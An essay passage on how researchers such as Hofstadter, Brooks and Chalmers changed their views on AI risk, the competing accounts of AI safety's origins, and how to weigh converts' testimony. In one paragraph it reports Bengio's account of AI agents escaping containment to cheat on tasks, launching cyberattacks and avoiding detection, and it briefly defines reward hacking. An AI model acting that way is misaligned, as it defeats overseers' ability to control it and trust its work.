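Mitchell's objection works well against stories in which a brilliant machine takes an order too literally, but less well against a machine that understands us perfectly and has different goals, as one of Brooks's readers had pointed out to him in 2017.

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, expects machines to become very intelligent and is not afraid of them. In AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, he predicts "a new renaissance for humanity" and says that the people who dominate others are rarely the cleverest. That is true of people, who differ fairly little in intelligence, but it is less reassuring when the gap is as large as the one between species. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees without being especially domineering towards them.

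Jerry Kaplan has been in the field nearly as long as Brooks. He earned his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 1979 and co-founded Teknowledge, one of the first companies to sell expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. He now teaches at Stanford. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), an interview published on the same day as Bengio's letter, he called the fear that machines will wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". He wanted the public to focus on nearer risks, such as cybersecurity and liability when a product causes harm.

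Like Brooks in 2014, Kaplan ridicules the idea of machines that turn against people out of malice, which Hinton's argument does not need.

Kaplan distinguishes chatbots, which he compares to a dog that can bark but not bite, from AI agents, which can act. Two weeks earlier, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio had described recent incidents in which agents from leading companies escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and tried to avoid detection. Bengio saw these as early evidence that companies are losing control of their systems. Kaplan discussed the same incidents but still dismissed an AI takeover as fantasy.

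### How the same evidence can divide people

An invented example shows how two careful scientists could draw different conclusions from the same program. In 2022, Ines and Paul both think there is a 5 per cent chance that current methods will lead to human-level AI. Both also think that, if the methods will, there is an 80 per cent chance that a program as capable as GPT-4 will appear by 2023. They disagree about how likely such a program is if the methods won't lead to human-level AI. Ines says 2 per cent, because she has always believed that fluent, sensible writing requires most of what human intelligence requires. Paul says 50 per cent, because he thinks that enough text and computing power might produce such writing anyway.

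GPT-4 appears, and both apply Bayes' rule. They take the probability that the methods work *and* produce GPT-4, and divide it by the total probability of GPT-4:

- Ines: (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.040 / 0.059 ≈ 68%
- Paul: (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.50) = 0.040 / 0.515 ≈ 8%

The two started with the same belief and saw the same program, and neither has made a mistake. Ines changed her mind because GPT-4 did something she had thought almost impossible without real progress towards human-level AI.

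Hofstadter and Bengio resemble Ines. Hofstadter had said for decades that analogy was the core of thought, and Bengio had said in 2016 that answering any question about a paragraph would show understanding. Kaplan and Mitchell are closer to Paul.

Paul's 50 per cent is legitimate only if he would have given the same figure before he saw GPT-4. People easily decide afterwards that a feat was never very hard. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that describing the content of an image would be among the most intellectually challenging things a machine could do, and would take at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a program that could write captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio told The New Yorker that the program merely associated objects with words, though he admitted that human intelligence might be the same thing. Brooks did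 something similar in 2023 when he concluded that much of language must be produced by rote.

More evidence should eventually bring Ines and Paul closer together. Suppose Paul thought AI had a 60 per cent chance of proving famous conjectures by 2026 if current methods lead to human-level AI, and a 10 per cent chance if they do not. The proofs of 2026 then multiply his odds by six, raising his estimate that current methods will lead to human-level AI from 8 per cent to about 34. If he instead decides after each new result that it was equally likely either way, his estimate will stay at 8 per cent.

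Two people who agree that human-level AI is coming can still disagree about the danger. If Ines and Paul both put the chance of human-level AI at 68 per cent, but she thought such machines had a 15 per cent chance of destroying humanity and he thought 1 per cent, she would estimate the overall risk at about 10 per cent and he would estimate it at 0.7 per cent. LeCun and Hinton disagree largely about the danger, and no test of a machine's abilities will settle that disagreement.

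People who agree on the probability can also disagree about what caution requires. Bengio recalls that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction a 10 per cent chance and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. His colleague Leo Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. The AAAI panel had mostly been cautious in Fermi's sense.

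### Counting the people who did not change

Hinton's resignation was news around the world, but newspapers do not report that a professor's opinion is unchanged. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 senior researchers change their minds, and that journalists profile all 50 but only one in fifty of the rest. The public then reads 50 profiles of people who changed their minds and 19 of people who did not, so nearly three quarters of the profiles are about the 5 per cent who changed. These invented numbers illustrate a real distortion. It affects Brooks and Hofstadter, whom people still quote on the subject partly because they changed their positions.

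Open letters have the same problem. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, counts the people who signed, but nobody knows how many scientists read the letter and declined to sign.

Surveys are a better guide than individual accounts because they include people who have no story to tell. Bostrom polled AI researchers around 2015, and the median respondent saw an even chance of human-level AI by 2050. The New Yorker called such surveys unscientific. But the typical respondent was already far closer to Kurzweil's dates than to the centuries Hofstadter and Brooks had expected.

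The best evidence about ChatGPT's effect comes from two surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran the first in the summer of 2022 and the second, which drew 2,778 replies, in the autumn of 2023. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast for when this would have a 50 per cent chance of happening moved 13 years earlier between the surveys, from 2060 to 2047. The median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent in both.

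Researchers as a group moved in the same direction as Hofstadter on timing, though much less far, and their views on danger hardly changed. Brooks went against the trend and kept moving his estimate further into the future.

Even these surveys cannot show how many individuals changed their minds, because only some people answered both times. Many new researchers entered AI in those years, and those who joined because of ChatGPT probably expected more from the field than the people already in it. The average forecast could therefore have moved several years closer even if no professors changed their minds.

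## What the reversals show about the origins of AI safety

Surveys show how researchers' expectations changed, but not where the fear of AI came from. Some writers trace AI safety to eminent scientists, some to futurist subcultures, and some to several sources that later merged. Brooks and Hofstadter are useful for comparing these accounts because both worked among scientists and argued with futurists.

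### The rival accounts

*TASRA* (2023), a paper on how AI could harm whole societies, traces the concern to scientists. It was written by the mathematician Andrew Critch and by Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* Bengio had read. They grant that fiction writers saw the danger first, naming Samuel Butler (1863) and Karel Čapek (1920). They then cite Turing's warnings of 1951 and a 1960 article by Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener worried that "the purpose put into the machine" might not be what people want. I. J. Good added the danger that a machine could improve itself until nobody could control it.

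Wiener described the problem of giving machines the wrong goals forty years before Yudkowsky founded an institute that came to specialise in it. But an early warning is one of a field's origins only if somebody passed it on. According to Chalmers, Good's article was "largely unappreciated at the time", and most AI researchers of the next few decades did no work on the danger. Vinge did build on Good's argument, but he was a science-fiction novelist as well as a mathematician.

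The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave the best-known version of the subculture account in 2024. They argued that the drive to build AGI comes from seven overlapping ideologies, and took the name TESCREAL from their initials:

- Transhumanism, and its early form extropianism.
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that people will soon create a superhuman intelligence.
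- Cosmism, which looks forward to new kinds of minds spreading through space.
- Rationalism, here meaning the community Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better.
- Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future matter enormously.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, as summarised by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, argues that the values behind the goal of building AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition", and that people in the movement to build it use the language of safety to evade accountability.

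Gebru and Torres were writing about the race to build AGI, not about AI safety itself. Globaia, which published a simplified guide to their paper, adds that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the argument directly to the safety movement and says it is no surprise that a field with these roots does not treat racism against Black people as catastrophic enough to address.

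Yudkowsky's career supports the subculture account. In 1998 he wrote, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity," and according to the magazine Arc, he founded the Singularity Institute two years later hoping to bring the singularity about. He concluded only later that a superintelligence without the right goals would by default kill everyone. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also starts the field's history with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In its account, the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned their philosophical worries into a technical research programme. One problem the 2016 paper covered was reward hacking, in which a program collects its reward without doing what its designers wanted.

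Other critics look to science fiction. In an interview, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)* (Hedges, 2026), the Harvard historian Jill Lepore said that technology leaders such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman talk fondly about the science fiction they read as boys. She thinks they often misunderstand it, a view she explains in Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*. But she said her own book is "not a book specifically about AI". It is about the wish to replace democratic government with machines, so we learn more from it about the owners of AI companies than about safety researchers. The writer Adam Becker comes closer to the origins of AI safety. Lawfare reports his view that longtermists, rationalists and singularity advocates form one loose community that draws on analytic philosophy and science fiction.

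However, both futurists and scientists have drawn on fiction. When Turing said in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, he referred his audience to Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces AI safety to several origins. Until about 2000, scientists and futurists speculated about AI. Yudkowsky and Bostrom then used the mathematics of decision theory to reason about idealised machines. Researchers increasingly experimented on real systems after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and deep learning showed what advanced AI might look like. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes how overlapping communities merged through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) adds ordinary engineering to these origins. Researchers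 who try to prove that an AI system will stay within set limits use methods that engineers developed for checking software and hardware, and their worries about reliability resemble those in aviation and nuclear power.

Almost every field has several roots, so this account is informative only if it tells us what came from where.

### Three tests of lineage

We can ask three questions about anyone who appears in this history.

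1. Where did the person first meet the idea? Dated texts are better evidence than memories. Chalmers felt that he had thought of the intelligence explosion himself, but he had already come across Moravec's *Mind Children*, which discusses it.
2. What evidence changed the person's mind? Timing matters here as well as the reasons people give. If someone knows an argument for twenty years and changes his forecast only when a new program appears, the program probably persuaded him.
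3. Who took the idea from the person? A citation, an acknowledgement or a student's recollection can show this. A resemblance cannot, because two people may have read the same book.

### Where Hofstadter's fear came from

Melanie Mitchell, who has known Hofstadter since she was his doctoral student, said in a November 2022 podcast interview that his worry "stems from him reading some of Ray Kurzweil's books about the Singularity". If she is right, one of the most famous academics to fear AI began to do so because of a futurist's books.

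Kurzweil's main books on the singularity, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), may have made Hofstadter's fear worse, but they did not start it. Hofstadter had already asked in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* whether AI programs would become superintelligent, and answered that he did not know. He wrote his essay about our successors in about 1993, and EMI frightened him in 1995.

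Moravec is a better candidate. *Mind Children* came out in 1988, and when Hofstadter described the 1993 essay to Horgan, he used Moravec's word "mindchildren" for the machines that might succeed us. Even if the idea came from Moravec, we still can't say whether it came from science or from a subculture, because he belonged to both. He ran a robotics laboratory at a leading university and wrote a book that transhumanists admired. Vinge is just as hard to classify.

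Mitchell was also speaking a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. She said that the singularity worried Hofstadter, but that he had not thought it would happen. So she was explaining why the prospect frightened him, and her remark cannot explain why he came to expect it soon.

Hofstadter's own account of why he changed his mind is convincing. He told Kim in 2023 that working systems had overturned his beliefs. Kurzweil's arguments alone were probably not enough to change his forecast, since he had debated Kurzweil in public in 2000, heard him again in 2006, and was still saying "centuries" in 2007.

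Hofstadter also told Kim that he had seen an interview in which Hinton said part of him regretted his life's work. This is the clearest sign that a mainstream scientist influenced Hofstadter. But he mentioned it after saying people may already have set the forest on fire, and did not give it as a reason for changing his mind. Hinton's regrets probably strengthened a fear that Hofstadter already had.

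The futurists therefore gave Hofstadter much of his picture of the future, in which people are relics beside their own successors, and what programs could do convinced him that it might come soon. Gebru and Torres could reply that the programs also came from futurist ideas, since companies built them in pursuit of AGI and Google, for example, hired Kurzweil. That may well explain why the programs exist, but Hofstadter was reacting to their abilities, which would have been the same if the companies had built them only to make money.

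### What Chalmers took from Hofstadter

Chalmers is the best-documented link between Hofstadter and later academic work on the singularity. In a 2012 reply to his critics, he recalled that he first thought about an intelligence explosion as a graduate student in Hofstadter's laboratory in the early 1990s, though he did not say that Hofstadter taught him the idea. He found the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997, along with the suggestion that machines might become faster and more intelligent at the same time. He wrote his 2010 paper after the Singularity Summit invited him to speak in 2009.

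In his paper on the singularity, Chalmers thanks Hofstadter for his comments. One footnote lists Hofstadter's 1999 and 2000 symposia among the few academic discussions of the subject, and another cites him as a sceptic about extrapolating from hardware and about forecasts measured in decades. Chalmers's clearest debts to Hofstadter are therefore a forum for discussing the singularity and some doubts about its timing.

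Hofstadter's guest speakers in 2000 included John Holland, who pioneered programs that evolve, and the astronomer Frank Drake, according to The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*. They spoke alongside Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy. People on the extropians' mailing list discussed the event that month.

Chalmers wanted to state the argument so precisely that anyone who rejected it would have to say which premise was false. His three premises were that human-level AI will come before long, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that.

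"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise assumes that nothing stops intelligent beings from using their ability to build intelligent machines. A nuclear war might stop them, or they might decide not to build the machines.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave intelligently. He uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts follow laws, almost exactly as Brooks did in *Flesh and Machines*. A critic may object that intelligence also needs a body or a culture. Chalmers replies that engineers could give the AI a robot body and other intelligent systems to live among.

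Chalmers's first premise allows a few centuries for human-level AI to arrive, which makes Hofstadter's 2007 position look much less sceptical. He supposed that human-level AI would come eventually, and the premise would be true if it came within that time. Brooks accepted the premise in 2008 and objected mainly to the idea that the later steps would be sudden. To reach his present position, neither man had to change his mind about whether human-level AI was possible.

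The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to the paper. Nine of the contributors were academic philosophers, eight were AI researchers and only one came from the Singularity Institute. By Chalmers's count, about four responses endorsed the singularity, eleven or so leaned towards it or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it. Dennett, who had spoken at Hofstadter's symposium on EMI, was one of the mild sceptics. People who think a topic is silly seldom write articles about it, so these figures are weak evidence of what philosophers in general thought. But the subject had entered an academic journal, with help from both Hofstadter's laboratory and Yudkowsky's website.

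Two contributors complained that other subjects were more important. Chalmers answered that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, and millions of others would still be free to think about the environment.

Hofstadter's books probably influenced AI safety more than his fear of AI did. Yudkowsky has called *Gödel, Escher, Bach* the most awesome book he ever read. In a 1983 column for *Scientific American*, Hofstadter argued that two perfectly rational players who face the same choice should cooperate, because each can expect the other to reason in the same way. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute later developed decision theories under which two copies of one program also cooperate. That work drew on his ideas about cooperation, not on his warning about AI. When Hofstadter gave that warning to engineers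 at Google, most of them did not see what worried him.

### Looking for Brooks's descendants

Brooks encountered futurist ideas early, in an ordinary scientific setting. According to Kurzweil's review of *Flesh and Machines*, Moravec was thinking about sky hooks, cables that would lift loads into space, when Brooks first met him at Stanford. Brooks adopted Moravec's scientific argument that intelligence depends on moving and seeing, but rejected his plan for copying minds. Brooks based his own forecast, that humans would merge with machines, mainly on implants that surgeons were already using.

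Brooks also heard the case for an intelligence explosion long before he spoke at the Singularity Summit. In 1996 Chalmers "advocated the possibility vigorously" in a discussion with Brooks and the AI researcher Doug Lenat on the Australian television programme *Lateline*. So Brooks had already heard the idea properly defended when he cited the behaviour of robots, cars and factories as evidence against it.

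If AI safety research had grown out of Brooks's merger forecast, we might expect histories of the field to mention him. Neither the short history in *TASRA* nor Burden's account of the years up to *Superintelligence* does. This is weak evidence, because short histories leave out nearly everybody, and these two also leave out Hofstadter.

What Brooks wrote in 2000 closely resembles the views of people who think that merging with machines would make AI safer. Kurzweil said so in 2017, and Musk has promoted brain implants partly as a way for people to keep up with AI. Hedges accuses Musk and Altman of wanting a future in which "man and machine merge in a dystopian harmony". But Kurzweil had his own version of the idea, and Musk took his term for the implant, "neural lace", from the novels of Iain M. Banks. There is no sign that Kurzweil or Musk got the idea from Brooks.

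Brooks's laboratory may also have influenced AI safety through Joanna Bryson, who worked on his humanoid robot Cog as a student in the 1990s. She noticed that visitors thought it would be wrong to unplug the robot, even though it did not yet work, and she later became a prominent researcher in AI ethics. The laboratory did influence her, but through the way people reacted to a robot, which had nothing to do with implants. She also works mainly on how people should treat and govern machines, not on preventing a takeover.

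Brooks has a looser connection to AI safety through engineering. He cares a great deal about machines that fail in the field, as do the researchers whom *AI Safety for Everyone* compares with aviation engineers. But engineers had these concerns long before Brooks built a robot. Safety researchers also argued about his essays, including on LessWrong in 2014, but they were responding to him as an opponent.

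So no AI safety work seems to have come from the merger forecast, perhaps because Brooks used it to tell people that there was nothing to fear. Someone who believed him had no reason to start a research programme.

### What each side can claim

Turing, Wiener and Good were the first scientists to warn of the danger from AI, but their profession did little to keep attention on it. While Yudkowsky's institute was recruiting, Hofstadter found the futurists' world "unsavory", the AAAI panel suggested reassuring the public, and Brooks soon told everybody to relax. This is a difficulty for people who trace AI safety to mainstream science, though they can point out that Hofstadter later changed his forecast because of programs he could try for himself, and that Chalmers began thinking about the subject in a university laboratory.

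The subculture account is better at explaining how people came across the idea. Moravec influenced Brooks, Hofstadter and probably Chalmers, and all three spoke at Singularity Summits.

The best objection, which Brennan makes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, is that people who share assumptions need not share an ideology. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths. Brennan grants that both men assume that human minds are nothing special and that the future will soon become very strange. But a medieval peasant, Brennan says, would also notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe citizens should choose their leaders by voting. Many people who worry about AI also reject transhumanism.

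Hofstadter thinks the singularity is very possible, but he finds the wish to live forever in a computer selfish. Brooks forecast much of what transhumanists hope for, but he called their movement dogmatic. Gebru and Torres can reasonably reply that they are explaining what drives the companies, not what every individual believes. But they then need evidence about the companies' founders and funders, and the views of Hofstadter and Brooks can do little to confirm or refute their argument.

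The account in which AI safety has several origins fits both men most easily. In that account, futurists supplied pictures of the future, engineers supplied the systems, and some academics put the argument in a form their colleagues could criticise. But it would have fitted almost as well if Kurzweil's graphs had converted Hofstadter in 2005. Neither Brooks nor Hofstadter has ever worked on AI safety, so a fairer test would be to put the same three questions to a few hundred people who do.

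### The genetic fallacy

Even a complete history of the ideas behind AI safety would not tell us whether AI is dangerous. Judging a claim true or false by its origin is known as the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream is a poor reason to believe in the ring and no reason to doubt it, and chemists accept the structure because of how benzene behaves.

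Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, comes close to this mistake. He dismisses the idea that AI systems could design better versions of themselves as a "trope" that Silicon Valley futurists "have been peddling" since the 1960s. But he links to a 1965 paper by Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, so he has the idea's origin wrong. Even if the idea had come from futurists, it could still be correct. Newport also makes two claims about the technology that evidence can settle. He argues that larger language models alone will not lead to superintelligence, and that researchers are many key innovations away from it.

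Citing Turing and Wiener to make the fear of AI respectable is the same mistake in reverse, because Turing, though a great scientist, never saw a large language model.

An idea's origin can still explain what its supporters overlook. *Whose Safety?* argues that the movement's habit of ranking catastrophes shaped the safety policies that leading AI companies publish. If those policies contain little about discrimination, the movement's history may help explain the gap. But someone has to read the policies to confirm the gap, and argue separately that it matters.

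Brennan thinks the quarrel between Torres and the longtermists is really about facts. Someone who believes AI may kill everybody within thirty years will worry more about AI than about climate change, and doesn't need an unusual philosophy to do so. This is mostly right, though people who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much weight to give future generations.

### Converts as witnesses

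The origins of a view matter more when the evidence for it is someone's testimony. If a scientist asks us to trust his judgment, we need to know what he has seen, what he understands and whom he has been listening to. Someone who has changed his mind often seems an especially good witness, because he knows the other side and found it hard to change. Hofstadter, for example, had to give up a view he had built his career on, and he hated the new one.

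In 2023 a LessWrong user posted long extracts from the Kim interview and argued that Hofstadter's new opinion deserved attention because many people had treated him as a trustworthy authority when he criticised GPT-3. That is a fair point against anyone who had relied on his earlier articles, but it gives others no reason to believe him. The interview differed so much from Hofstadter's recent article in The Atlantic that the poster wondered whether it was fake and looked for signs of a hoax before accepting it.

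The poster then wondered which other experts held private views that differed from their public ones. One commenter had heard that LeCun might secretly be more worried than he admitted. Another asked what LeCun would gain by ridiculing people he agreed with. Hofstadter said publicly that he was afraid, but his fear is not evidence that LeCun is afraid too.

David Brooks's column lost information in another way. Its headline, "Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed", repeated a phrase from the Kim interview but omitted that Hofstadter went on to say he did not know what he meant by "soon". Brooks did include his own objection to Hofstadter's view, which let readers judge it.

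Horgan quoted the column to Hofstadter two years later and asked whether he still felt that way. A reader who saw the podcast, the LessWrong post, the column and Horgan's interview would have come across the fear of one person, Hofstadter, four times.

The same problem arises when converts listen to each other. Suppose you give a claim a 5 per cent chance of being true, and each expert's independent judgment should triple the odds. Three independent experts would multiply the odds by 27, raising the probability to about 59 per cent. If two of them are only repeating the third, the odds merely triple, and the probability rises to about 14 per cent. Hofstadter had watched Hinton's interview before he spoke to Kim, and he and Hinton were reacting to the same few programs. Their opinions together are stronger evidence than one opinion but weaker than two independent ones. Tracing who influenced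 whom helps us avoid counting one judgment twice.

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI might kill everyone. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, written afterwards in October 2026, Ball complains that journalists rarely question where such claims come from. He says the prevailing assumption was that since these people make the technology, "surely they know best". He is right that building a system does not make someone an expert on the future of humanity. But he also calls the danger a story that the AI industry has imposed on the public. That does not explain Hofstadter's fear, since he has no AI product to sell and was frightened twenty years before OpenAI existed.

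Anyone who treats Hofstadter's change of mind as evidence of danger also has to consider Rodney Brooks, who moved the other way and knows far more about building machines. Brooks can better judge how long a robot takes to become reliable, and Hofstadter can better judge whether a program has made a good analogy, but neither has special knowledge of what a superintelligence would do.
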